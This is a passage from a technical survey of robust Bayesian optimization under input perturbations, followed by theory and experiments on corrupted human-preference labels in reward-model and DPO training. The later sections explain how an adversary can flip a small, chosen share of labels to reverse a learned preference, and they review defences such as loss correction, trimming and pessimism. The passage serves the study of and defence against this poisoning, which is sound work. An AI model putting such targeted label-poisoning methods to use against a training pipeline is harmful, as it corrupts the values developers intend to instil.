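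The new rate matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. It is also the best known rate for ordinary search, so for a fixed ξ, protecting against perturbations does not change how fast regret can fall.

The constants make the advantage smaller in practice. Suppose B = 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, λ = 0.01, there are 10,000 possible inputs, and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure. With γ_T = 20 and T = 10,000, StableOpt's bound is about 0.46. The proof for robust-BPE gives a bound of about 1.5, which is useless if f ranges from 0 to 1.

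Much of this difference comes from the choice of the reported point. The proof bounds the regret of every surviving candidate by 6βσ. If the user instead reports the candidate with the highest guaranteed lower bound, as StableOpt does, its regret is at most 2βσ. The bound then falls to about 0.49, nearly the same as StableOpt's. For larger γ_T, robust-BPE has the better guarantee.

### Choosing the radius and the distance

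Both algorithms require the user to specify ξ. In the example with two peaks, a user who assumes ξ = 0.01 when the adversary can move the input by 0.06 will choose the narrow peak and may get 0 instead of 0.64. A user who assumes 0.06 when the true limit is 0.005 will choose the broad peak, which guarantees 0.79, when the narrow one would have guaranteed 0.90.

Underestimating the radius does more harm here than overestimating it, but a very large radius makes the method useless. At ξ = 0.3, every input has a guaranteed value of 0, so the max-min rule no longer ranks either peak above a flat region. Saday and colleagues describe the same trade-off for robust optimization in general, and Christianson and Gramacy note that practitioners are reluctant to fix a radius in advance.

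The user must also choose a distance measure that puts different settings on a common scale. A laser's gas pressure and focal position have different units, and one may drift much more than the other. In the Lake Zürich test, the experimenters avoided this problem by setting separate limits for depth and length.

### Finding the worst nearby input

StableOpt solves a max-min problem on the model in every round, which needs no new readings but can take a lot of computation. In the polynomial test, each of the 10,000 grid points had about 380 others within reach of a perturbation, so checking them all was easy. The number of points within reach grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the neighbourhood is a box with 11 grid points along each side, it contains 121 points for two variables and about 26 billion for ten.

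For continuous inputs, Bogunovic and colleagues suggest an approximate local search. The guarantee weakens by the size of the search error, so if the search misses the lowest lower bound by 0.1, the guaranteed limit on robust regret rises by 0.1.

Christianson and Gramacy use an approximation that needs less computation because it checks only the corners of a box around each input. With ten variables it checks 1,024 corners, but it can still miss a valley in the middle of the box. The true worst case can be hard to compute when the uncontrolled conditions are continuous, so *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* scores the methods by a different kind of regret.

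An exact solution can still be too cautious. Suppose a third region has the value 0.95 everywhere except in a trench 0.002 wide, where it is 0.3. If the trench is within reach, the guaranteed value is 0.3, and the max-min rule prefers the broad peak, whose guaranteed value is 0.64. That is the right choice against a saboteur who knows where the trench is. But if ordinary wear shifts the input randomly by up to 0.06 in either direction, the input lands in the trench less than 2% of the time. The average value is then about 0.94 in the third region and 0.72 at the broad peak.

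## When the size of the perturbation is unknown

Max-min methods such as StableOpt require the user to specify the perturbation radius ξ. In the earlier example with two triangular peaks (heights 1 and 0.8, half-widths 0.05 and 0.3), a user who set the radius too small chose the narrow peak and had no protection. Setting the radius too large can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the function also has a flat stretch with the value 0.4 that extends 0.5 to either side of its middle. At a radius of 0.20, the broad peak guarantees only 0.27, so a user who assumes that radius chooses the middle of the flat stretch. If the adversary can move the input by only 0.06, the user gets 0.4, when the broad peak would have guaranteed 0.64. With no perturbation, the broad peak would have given 0.8.

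### Starting from an acceptable value

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for seeking an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In robust satisficing, the user sets an acceptable value τ and looks for the input that holds up best against shifts of any size. Saday and colleagues measure this robustness in two ways.

The critical radius r_τ(x) is the largest distance r such that f(x′) ≥ τ at every x′ within r of x. The best input is the one with the largest critical radius.

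The fragility κ_τ(x) measures how fast the shortfall grows:

κ_τ(x) = max over x′ ≠ x of (τ − f(x′)) / d(x, x′), for inputs with f(x) ≥ τ.

The best input has the lowest fragility. It guarantees at least τ − κ_τ(x)·d after a shift of any distance d.

With τ = 0.6, the top of the narrow peak has a critical radius of 0.02 and a fragility of 12. The top of the broad peak has a critical radius of 0.075 and a fragility of 2, so it is better on both measures. The flat stretch never reaches τ.

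Critical radius and fragility can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input has the value 0.7 up to a distance of 0.1, where f drops to zero, while another has the value 0.65 and f falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 of distance. For τ = 0.6, the first input is better by critical radius (0.1 against 0.05), but the second is better by fragility (0.92 against 6). After a shift of 0.2, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.45. Fragility is the better measure if the user can accept a small shortfall, and critical radius is better if any value below τ is worthless.

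Saday and colleagues also define a family of rules between these two. Each rule chooses the point that guarantees a value of at least τ − (k·d)^p with the smallest possible k. Setting p = 1 gives the fragility rule, and as p grows, the chosen point approaches the one with the largest critical radius.

If f is continuous and the largest critical radius is r, the input that achieves it also solves the max-min problem for ξ = r. Any input with a higher guaranteed value at r would stay above τ under slightly larger shifts, and so would have a larger critical radius. In the example, a user who sets τ = 0.6 is therefore choosing a radius of 0.075 without having to specify it.

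### AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2

The two algorithms of Saday and colleagues work in a harder setting than StableOpt, because the adversary also shifts the inputs during the search. In each round the learner picks an input, and the adversary moves it by at most ξ_t, which the learner doesn't know. The learner then sees the shifted input x_t and a noisy observation of the function at that point.

AdveRS-1 calculates the fragility of every input using the upper confidence bound in place of f, and picks the input with the lowest fragility. AdveRS-2 calculates the critical radius in the same way and picks the input with the largest radius. An unexplored region has high upper bounds, so it looks robust until observations lower those bounds.

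Ordinary regret makes little sense here, since the user only wants to reach τ. Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls from τ and ignores any excess:

Σ max(0, τ − f(x_t)).

Robust satisficing regret uses a lower benchmark, the value that the least fragile input guarantees. With κ_τ for the lowest fragility, it is

Σ max(0, τ − κ_τ·ξ_t − f(x_t)).

With τ = 0.6, if the learner picks the top of the broad peak and the adversary moves the input by 0.1, the value is 0.53. The lenient regret is 0.07, but the robust satisficing regret is zero because its benchmark is only 0.4.

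| Algorithm | Lenient regret | Robust satisficing regret | Condition on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1 | 4β_T√(Tγ_T) + B·Σξ_t | 4β_T√(Tγ_T) | Some input reaches τ |
| AdveRS-2 | 4β_T√(Tγ_T) | 4β_T√(Tγ_T) | Some input stays above τ under every shift of size ξ_t, in every round |

In the proof for AdveRS-2, the upper bounds lie above f, so the critical radius calculated for the chosen input is at least the largest true critical radius, which is assumed to be at least ξ_t. The upper bound is therefore at least τ wherever the adversary moves the input. This limits the shortfall below τ to at most 2βσ(x_t), and because the learner samples at x_t, these shortfalls can be summed as in the analysis of GP-UCB.

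The extra term for AdveRS-1 grows in proportion to T if the shifts do not shrink. The theorem measures shifts by the kernel distance d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)), because f can change by at most B times this distance. Under the SE kernel, the size of a small shift is roughly its length divided by the length-scale. With B = 1 and shifts of a tenth of a length-scale, the term reaches 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 and τ = 1, any learner loses at least 0.1 per round when an adversary lowers every input by 0.1.

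The bound on robust satisficing regret has no such term, but it can guarantee very little. With τ = 0.6 and a fragility of 2, a shift of 0.3 lowers the benchmark to zero, so the learner has no regret whatever happens.

Saday and colleagues tested the algorithms on a modified version of the polynomial from the 2018 StableOpt experiments, with 100 runs per test. When the shifts were small enough for some input to stay above τ, AdveRS-2 consistently reached τ. StableOpt's regret grew linearly with the number of rounds when its radius was half or four times the true one. AdveRS-1 did not always reach τ but did better than StableOpt with a wrong radius. With shifts three times as large, no input could stay above τ and every method had linear regret, with the p = 2 version having the least.

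Another test on the same function used random shifts. The table gives the average lenient regret for three of the five thresholds.

| Method | τ = −30 | τ = −10 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 12.81 |
| AdveRS-2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| StableOpt, radius 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| StableOpt, radius 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 15.68 |
| StableOpt, radius 1.52 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 18.24 |

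AdveRS-2 had the lowest regret at every threshold. StableOpt came close when its radius suited τ, but the suitable radius fell from 1.52 to 0.10 as τ rose. The comparison somewhat favours the satisficing algorithms because it measures every method by its shortfall from τ, and StableOpt does not receive τ as an input.

The diabetes test used a simulator, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of type 1 diabetes. After the patient announces how much carbohydrate the coming meal contains, the learner chooses an insulin dose between 0 and 15 units to keep blood glucose after the meal close to a target. The true amount of carbohydrate differs from the announcement by a random error with a standard deviation of 32, about the amount in two slices of bread. No method achieved sublinear regret. StableOpt did best when its radius equalled the standard deviation of the error, but both satisficing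 algorithms beat it when the radius was three times too large or too small.

In a third test, on a controller that balances a pendulum, AdveRS-2 beat StableOpt even when StableOpt had the correct radius, while AdveRS-1 had linear regret.

### Searching with clean inputs

*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) considers a search in which inputs are exact until someone uses the recommendation. The motivating example is a professional who measures every ingredient exactly when developing a cake recipe that other people will later bake less precisely. The objective is the same critical radius that AdveRS-2 maximizes. Because inputs are exact during the search, however, the learner can choose where to take readings, and the best places are usually away from the input it will recommend.

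Their algorithm, MRSBO, picks the evaluation that should reveal the most about the best input and its critical radius:

1. It draws about a hundred random functions from the GP posterior. Each is a possible version of f.
2. For each function, it finds points where the value equals τ. It starts from points spread over the whole domain and moves each one towards the threshold.
3. It then finds the input above the threshold that is farthest from all these points. This gives one possible answer: an input x* and its critical radius r*.
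4. For each input it might evaluate, it calculates how much a typical answer would narrow down the reading there, and evaluates the input where this effect is largest.

Step 4 uses the fact that f(x) must be at least τ if x lies within r* of x*, which rules out the lower part of the prediction at x. Outside that distance, the algorithm treats the answer as uninformative. Suppose x lies within the radius in every sampled answer, and readings have no noise. If the model predicts exactly τ at x, the answer rules out half of the prediction, a gain of 0.69 nats of information. If the prediction is two standard deviations above τ, the gain is only 0.08 nats. The algorithm therefore concentrates its evaluations around the edge of the acceptable region. In a two-dimensional illustration, it often took no early readings near its final recommendation.

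Kinnunen and colleagues compared MRSBO with AdveRS-2, StableOpt and a standard search for the maximum on five problems with two or three variables. They ran each search 30 times, with 20 evaluations per variable. Regret was the difference between the largest critical radius and the critical radius of the recommended input. They tested two thresholds per problem, and MRSBO had the lowest or joint lowest regret in seven of the ten cases. AdveRS-2 did in the other three, by small margins.

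AdveRS-2 is designed for searches with an adversary, so the experimenters simulated one that shifted its inputs at random by up to the true best radius. For StableOpt, they simulated worst-case shifts chosen by the lower confidence bound. They did not try worst-case shifts with AdveRS-2, although these would also have moved its evaluations towards the edge of the acceptable region. Some of MRSBO's advantage may therefore come from the choice of simulated adversary.

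MRSBO also scales better with the number of variables. The other two robust methods searched a grid, which had 27,000 points for three variables. MRSBO follows gradients instead and handled six variables. On a six-variable function with a maximum of about 3.3, it did well for low thresholds τ. When τ was close to the maximum, all acceptable inputs lay near the peak and the standard search was faster. MRSBO has no regret bound or proof of convergence.

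### Random shifts

Shifts are often random, and the user may know roughly how they are distributed. A natural goal is then to choose x to maximize the average value E[f(x + δ)], where δ is the random shift. Averaging a GP over δ gives another GP, so a learner can model the averaged function directly from observations of f, as *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) does.

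If the shift in the earlier example is equally likely to be anything up to 0.02 in either direction, the average value is 0.80 at the top of the narrow peak and 0.77 at the top of the broad one. The worst-case values are 0.60 and 0.75, so a user should choose the narrow peak to maximize the average and the broad peak to maximize the worst case.

The search is harder if perturbations also affect the evaluations made during it and the learner does not observe exactly where each observation was taken. *Bayesian optimisation under uncertain inputs* (2019) gives an algorithm with guarantees for noisy inputs, and *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) allows any distribution of perturbations that the learner can sample from.

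*Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise* (Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure between the average and the worst case for manufactured products that must meet several specifications at once. For a single objective, this measure is value-at-risk, the level that the result meets or exceeds with a chosen probability. In the earlier example of a region worth 0.95 with a narrow trench at 0.3, random wear lands in the trench 1.7% of the time, so the value-at-risk is 0.95 for a probability of 95% and 0.3 for 99%.

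### When the distribution itself is uncertain

A user may have only an estimate of how conditions vary. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) studies a function f(x, c), where the learner chooses x and the environment draws the condition c from an unknown distribution. The learner has a reference distribution P and assumes that the true distribution is within a distance ρ of P.

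In the earlier laser cutter example, x is the cutter's setting and c is the thickness of the metal sheet. According to past records, 10% of the sheets are thick and the rest are standard. The user allows for an error of 20 percentage points in the share of thick sheets.

| Setting | Standard sheet | Thick sheet | Average at 10% thick | Lowest average, at up to 30% thick | Worst sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
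| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.755 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.72 |

The last three columns correspond to three objectives:

- Average case: max over x of E_{c∼P}[f(x, c)], which picks A.
- Distributionally robust: max over x of the lowest E_{c∼Q}[f(x, c)] among all distributions Q within ρ of P, which picks B.
- Worst case: max over x of min over c of f(x, c), which picks C.

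The middle objective equals the average case when ρ = 0 and the worst case once ρ is large enough to allow for every sheet being thick.

For each x, the algorithm of Kirschner and colleagues finds the least favourable distribution, using upper confidence bounds in place of f. It then picks the x with the highest resulting average. They measure the distance between two distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with norm at most 1 under a chosen kernel. Finding the least favourable distribution requires solving an optimization problem for every x, which becomes slow when there are many possible conditions.

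Other distances give simpler formulas. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context* (Micheli, Balta and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability moves and how far. Its score is the average upper bound minus ρ times the steepest slope of that bound as the condition changes. If thick sheets are 1 mm thicker than standard ones, moving 20% of the probability gives ρ = 0.2 mm. For setting A, with f known, the score is 0.885 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.755, as in the table. The formula in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) subtracts half the radius times the range of predictions across conditions. If the radius includes both the 20 points that thick sheets gain and the 20 that standard sheets lose, this also gives 0.755.

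Kirschner and colleagues' regret bound is the usual GP-UCB bound plus a term proportional to the sum of the radii over all rounds. If the radius is fixed, the bound therefore allows regret to grow in proportion to T. They argue that this seems unavoidable without further assumptions. If every sheet during the search is standard, the learner gets no data on how its settings perform on thick ones. In a simulator, the learner can also choose the condition, so it tests the one it is most uncertain about and the extra term disappears.

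If all conditions come from one fixed distribution, the radius can be set from past records. With probability 1 − δ, the MMD between the true distribution and t recorded conditions is at most (2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√t. For 100 sheets and δ = 5%, this bound is 0.44. If the kernel treats the two thicknesses as unrelated, a radius of 0.44 allows the share of thick sheets to be off by 31 percentage points, whereas the usual margin of error for a share of 10% is about 6 points. The radius shrinks like 1/√t, so the extra regret grows only like √T.

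The protection may not help when the records are this reliable. In tests where the search learned the distribution from past conditions, Micheli and colleagues found that a version with ρ = 0 performed about as well as the robust one. The robust version had lower regret when the reference distribution stayed wrong.

A larger comparison gave similar results. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (Ramazyan and Derkach, 2026) compares nine methods on nine problems, with 200 rounds each. Its proposed method had the best average rank, 2.0, followed by the ρ = 0 method of Micheli and colleagues at 2.6. The robust Wasserstein version was fourth at 4.0, and StableOpt was last at 8.9. The differences between the proposed method and the next three were not statistically significant. Although the proposed method is derived from a Wasserstein ball, its final formula averages over past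 conditions and adds a bonus where several GP models disagree. None of the three best methods lowers an input's score for sensitivity to a change in the distribution. But the comparison measured average performance under the true distribution, which StableOpt does not try to maximize.

### Which number is easiest to justify

A radius is the natural choice when something physically limits the shift, such as a valve with a specified tolerance.

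A threshold is easier to justify when someone outside the search has already set it. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, argue this for insulin doses, because clinicians work with a range of safe glucose levels, while the distribution of patients' errors in counting carbohydrates is hard to specify. Their algorithm applies the fragility rule to distributions, so it needs τ but not ρ. In the laser example with τ = 0.8, it would choose setting B, because A loses value faster as thick sheets become more common and C never reaches 0.8.

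Without such an outside standard, the user can misjudge τ in the same two ways as ξ. In the example with three regions, τ = 0.9 leads to the narrow peak, with a critical radius of only 0.005, and τ = 0.3 leads to the flat stretch. However, satisficing gives the user an estimate of the critical radius to check against what they know about the machine. If the estimate is 0.075 and the valve might drift by 0.1, the user needs a lower τ or a valve that drifts less.

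A distance between distributions is easiest to justify when there are many records and future conditions will come from the same source. One supplier's records are little help in predicting how much the next supplier's sheets will differ. The guarantee also covers only the average. Setting B averages at least 0.805 as long as no more than 30% of the sheets are thick, but each thick sheet comes out at 0.70, so a customer who rejects anything below 0.75 would reject every thick sheet.

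## Preference labels as corrupted observations

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the observations are judgments instead of measurements. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and labels one as better. Some of these labels are wrong, either through carelessness or on purpose.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

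p = S(r₁ − r₂), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons provide information only about differences between scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln S(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the language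 model's own probabilities.

The parts correspond to those of Bayesian optimization as follows.

| Bayesian optimization | Learning from preferences |
|---|---|
| Input x | A prompt with a pair of answers |
| True function f | The reward behind people's uncorrupted judgments |
| Observation y | A label, 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 if not |
| Noise | The chance element in the Bradley–Terry formula |
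| Corruption c_t | A flipped label, which is a corruption of size 1 |
| Corruption budget C | The number of flipped labels |
| Regret | How far the reward of the chosen answers falls short of the best |

Di, He and Gu (2024) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* that limiting the total size of the corruptions to preference labels is the same as limiting their number, since every flip has size 1. A single label therefore can't be wrong by a very large amount, unlike a reading from a broken sensor.

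The match is close in the equations too. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights θ, and let φ_i be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i. Ordinary regression on numerical readings solves

λθ + Σ (φ_i·θ − y_i) φ_i = 0,

and the Bradley–Terry model solves

λθ + Σ (S(φ_i·θ) − y_i) φ_i = 0.

The label takes the place of the reading, and a flip changes y_i by exactly 1.

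A label can favour the worse answer without having been flipped. If people prefer the first answer 70% of the time, then 30% of the uncorrupted labels favour the second. The theory treats these as noise, so counting the labels that favour the second answer doesn't give the number of flips.

### Random and chosen flips

If a share ρ of the labels flips at random, a label favours the first answer with probability

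p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

If each label is flipped with probability ρ = 0.2, a preference of 0.7 for the better answer becomes 0.62. Flipping multiplies the lead over 50% by 1 − 2ρ, so the better answer stays ahead as long as ρ is below one half. The learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to detect the smaller lead, which is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

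An adversary who chooses which preference labels to flip can do far more damage than the same number of random flips, so the number of wrong labels alone does not measure the harm. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and prefer the first by 55 to 45. An adversary who flips six of the 55 labels favoring the first answer gives the second a majority of 51 to 49. Random flips at a rate of 6% would leave the first answer ahead, by 54.4 to 45.6 on average.

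Random flips can also reverse the order of a pair if they are concentrated on hard cases. If people misread a subtle pair 60% of the time, a preference probability of 0.7 becomes 0.46 and the order reverses, even if the average flip rate over the whole dataset is low.

### Correcting for random flips

Even when random flips preserve the order of the scores, they distort the differences between them. At ρ = 0.2, a score difference of 0.85 looks like 0.49, while a difference of 4 looks like 1.3. Rescaling the scores cannot undo this distortion because large differences shrink by a larger factor than small ones.

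Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. For a known flip rate ρ, they use

[(1 − ρ) · loss(recorded label) − ρ · loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ρ).

If labels are flipped with probability ρ = 0.2 and a model scores the truly preferred answer 2 points higher, the corrected loss is −0.54 when the recorded label is right and 2.79 when it is wrong. The average over the flips is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which is the uncorrected loss on the true label.

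For DPO with fixed features and data that cover all of them, they prove an error bound of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ) after n comparisons. With weaker coverage, their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves this rate to n^(−1/2) for the same method, so a hundredfold increase in data reduces the bound by a factor of 10 instead of 3.2.

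Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 large, a language model, which they trained to complete movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences for 10,000 training pairs, then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the trained models' average scores from the same classifier. Label smoothing is an older method that adds a share ρ of the opposite label's loss, whereas the correction subtracts it.

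| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The test was favourable to the correction because the flips were random and the experimenters had set their rate. They had also removed pairs whose true scores were close. On a dataset of human conversations, with the flip rate set to 10%, the corrected loss raised a Llama-2-7b model's win rate against the human-preferred answers by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

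A developer rarely knows ρ and has to tune it on held-out data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that learns the preferences along with a flip probability that varies between examples. With unlimited data, the method's corrected loss has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean labels. But the proof that the flip probabilities converge assumes a reward model that already predicts the true preferences, which is hard to obtain from flipped labels.

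### When the learner chooses the comparisons

If flips are deliberate, the learner can best protect itself by choosing which options to compare, as in a dueling bandit with K options. In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) added an adversary who sees the outcomes of all possible comparisons and flips some before the learner picks its pair. They assume that one option beats every other more than half the time, but the rest need not have a consistent order. A comparison between two inferior options may therefore give no information about the best one.

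Their algorithm keeps a current champion and compares it with a randomly drawn challenger in every round. The challenger becomes the champion as soon as it has won more of their past comparisons than it has lost. Like the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, theirs draws weak options less often but never drops them. The corruption adds regret of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest amount by which the best option's probability of beating another option exceeds 50%. Flipped comparisons between two inferior options do not count towards C, and the learner does not need to know C.

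With ten options and Δ = 0.1, each flip adds about 1,000 to this bound, ignoring constants. Saha and Gaillard reduced the corruption term to order C in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), according to a comparison by Di and colleagues.

A language model faces a different prompt each time, so it cannot learn about each answer separately. Di and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is linear in d known features. Their adversary is strong and also sees the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The algorithm adapts the uncertainty weighting of He and colleagues. It picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated scores plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. The regret is of order

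(d√T + dC)/κ,

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve S over the score differences that can occur.

The slope matters because S is nearly flat when one option is strongly preferred. Lowering the preference probability by one percentage point reduces the score difference by only 0.04 near 50%, but from 6.0 to 4.4 near 99.8%. κ is about 0.1 if all scores lie between −1 and 1, but about 0.0025 if they lie between −3 and 3, which makes the bound about 40 times larger.

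Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound for every such curve. For the Bradley–Terry curve, a second algorithm removes κ from the √T term of the regret, but κ remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can reserve its flips for lopsided comparisons.

Wider confidence bounds would also protect the learner. If every slope is at least κ, the lemma that limits how far corruption can move a GP's prediction carries over with an extra factor of 1/κ, for a suitably scaled regularizer. The Euclidean norm of C flips is √C, so the corruption term would be of order √(C·T·γ_T)/κ. For a linear reward with d = 10, a million comparisons and 1,000 flips, this term is about 100,000/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and weighting reduces it to 10,000/κ.

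Even the weighted bound is informative only when few labels are flipped. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 features and scores between −1 and 1, its corruption term exceeds the largest possible regret once about 4% of the labels are flipped. With 384 features, this threshold falls to about 0.1%.

If C is unknown, the learner can again guess it. A guess of √T hardly changes the order of the regret on uncorrupted labels, and the earlier two-option argument implies that no nearly optimal learner can tolerate many more than √T flips. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar trade-off in a gradient-based dueling algorithm, which learns more slowly from clean labels when it is set to tolerate more corruption.

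**Rare bad outcomes.** *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026) extended the weighting method to learners that optimize the average of their worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, the ordinary part of the regret bound grows by a factor of about 3 and the corruption term by a factor of 10. A flipped label that concerns only those outcomes affects their average up to ten times as much as the overall average. The learner gets only one label per attempt, so it relies on weights instead of repeated readings. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted version had lower regret than an unweighted one that also allowed for corruption.

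**Several imperfect sources.** People can also disagree with the intended standard without anyone flipping a label. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures corruption as the gap between an annotator's preference probability and an ideal judge's. If the ideal judge would prefer the first answer with probability 0.7 and an annotator does so with probability 0.6, the comparison adds 0.1 to that annotator's total corruption. Each of M annotators has a total budget of ω over T rounds.

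The regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, and Shi and colleagues prove that nearly all of this is unavoidable. With 10,000 rounds, four annotators and ω = 50, the bound is about 100, ignoring constants. Increasing the number of annotators to 100 lowers it only to 60, because they may all share the same bias. An algorithm that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T, or 5,000 in this example. If every annotator is off by 0.1 in every comparison, ω grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret.

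### When the labels are a fixed dataset

Many reward models learn from previously collected comparisons, so the learner cannot check a doubtful label by collecting more labels for the same pair.

Suppose 1,000 of a million comparisons test whether an answer should admit uncertainty, and people prefer the answer that does by 550 to 450. An adversary who flips 60 of the majority's labels, or 0.006% of the dataset, changes the result to 490 against 510. If the dataset grows tenfold and the adversary flips the same share, the result is 4,900 against 5,100, so the larger dataset makes the learner more confident in the wrong preference. A learner that could choose its comparisons would keep requesting labels on this question until an adversary with a fixed budget ran out of flips.

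The error depends on the share q of flipped labels and on coverage v, which measures how much information the data contain about the least-tested feature. To compute v, average (φ_i·u)² over the pairs for each unit vector u, then take the smallest of these averages. If the feature in the example differs by 1 in 0.1% of the pairs and by 0 in the rest, v is at most 0.001. The ratio q/v is then at least 0.06, which equals the drop in the preference from 55% to 49%.

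Zhou and colleagues prove an error of order

(q + 1/√n)/(κv)

for linear rewards with n labels, again leaving out logarithmic factors. The term with 1/√n disappears as the dataset grows, but q/(κv) remains if the flipped share stays the same. Since v can be at most 1/d when feature differences have length at most 1, this remaining error is at least of order dq/κ. That equals the corruption term of Di and colleagues per round, so the main advantage of choosing the comparisons is better coverage.

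### Trimming and pessimism

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues) began the study of adversarial flips in Bradley–Terry rankings. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to training a system on the resulting rewards. In this setting, the adversary can change both the labels and the compared behaviour in a fraction q of the dataset.

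The algorithm first fits the reward model by trimming. It fits the model to the comparisons, keeps the fraction 1 − q that the model fits best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

Trimming cannot undo every attack. In the earlier example, flips turned a majority of 55 to 45 into 49 to 51. If the algorithm may drop six labels, it can drop six that favor the second answer, leaving 49 to 45, or six that favor the first, leaving 43 to 51. The more lopsided result fits the Bradley–Terry model better, so trimming selects the wrong answer. No other method can guarantee the right one, because the labels would be the same if people really preferred the second answer by 51 to 49.

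When coverage is weak, Mandal and colleagues add pessimism. They keep every reward function that explains the data well enough and choose the behaviour whose worst-case reward across those functions is highest. For instance, if the data allow a reward between 0.5 and 3.5 for one answer and between 1.2 and 1.8 for another, they would choose the second. GP-UCB would instead try the first answer to learn more about it, but a fixed dataset doesn't allow new observations.

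| What the data must cover | Growth of the error with q | For q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | Slightly more than q | About 0.01 |
| The directions that matter for the target behaviour | q^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| The target's average features, by a different measure | √q | 0.10 |

The last column leaves out all other factors, including the number of features and the length of the task. Zhou and colleagues improved the middle row to √q for an adversary who can flip only labels. They also found that the original proof for full coverage had mistakenly left out the factor 1/κ.

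Pessimism also explains why reward models and DPO need different data. A pessimistic learner with a reward model needs data about the behaviour it will be compared with. Standard DPO doesn't estimate its uncertainty, so its guarantee requires data about every behaviour the model could learn.

Correcting for random label flips can make an adversary's flips more harmful. Some systems deliberately flip labels at random to hide each person's answer, then correct the loss for the known flip rate ρ. The correction magnifies every label by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). If the adversary acts before the random flips, those flips shrink the effect of its changes by the same factor, which cancels the magnification. If it acts afterwards, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the damage grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ), or about 1.7 for ρ = 0.2.

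### Removing the most influential comparisons

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence that does not try to detect false labels. During training, each comparison contributes a gradient that updates the model's weights. For DPO with fixed features, flipping a label changes this gradient by a vector proportional to φ_i at every stage of training. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

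Trim-K removes the C comparisons with the largest possible effect. The adversary may have flipped others, but each of those can do only limited harm. A softer version gives the C comparisons less weight instead of removing them. The theorem bounds how far the trained model can end up from one trained on the full clean dataset. Part of that distance comes from the useful data that the defence discards. The bound assumes that the model's weights stay in a bounded region, and it can be large if the loss is nearly flat there.

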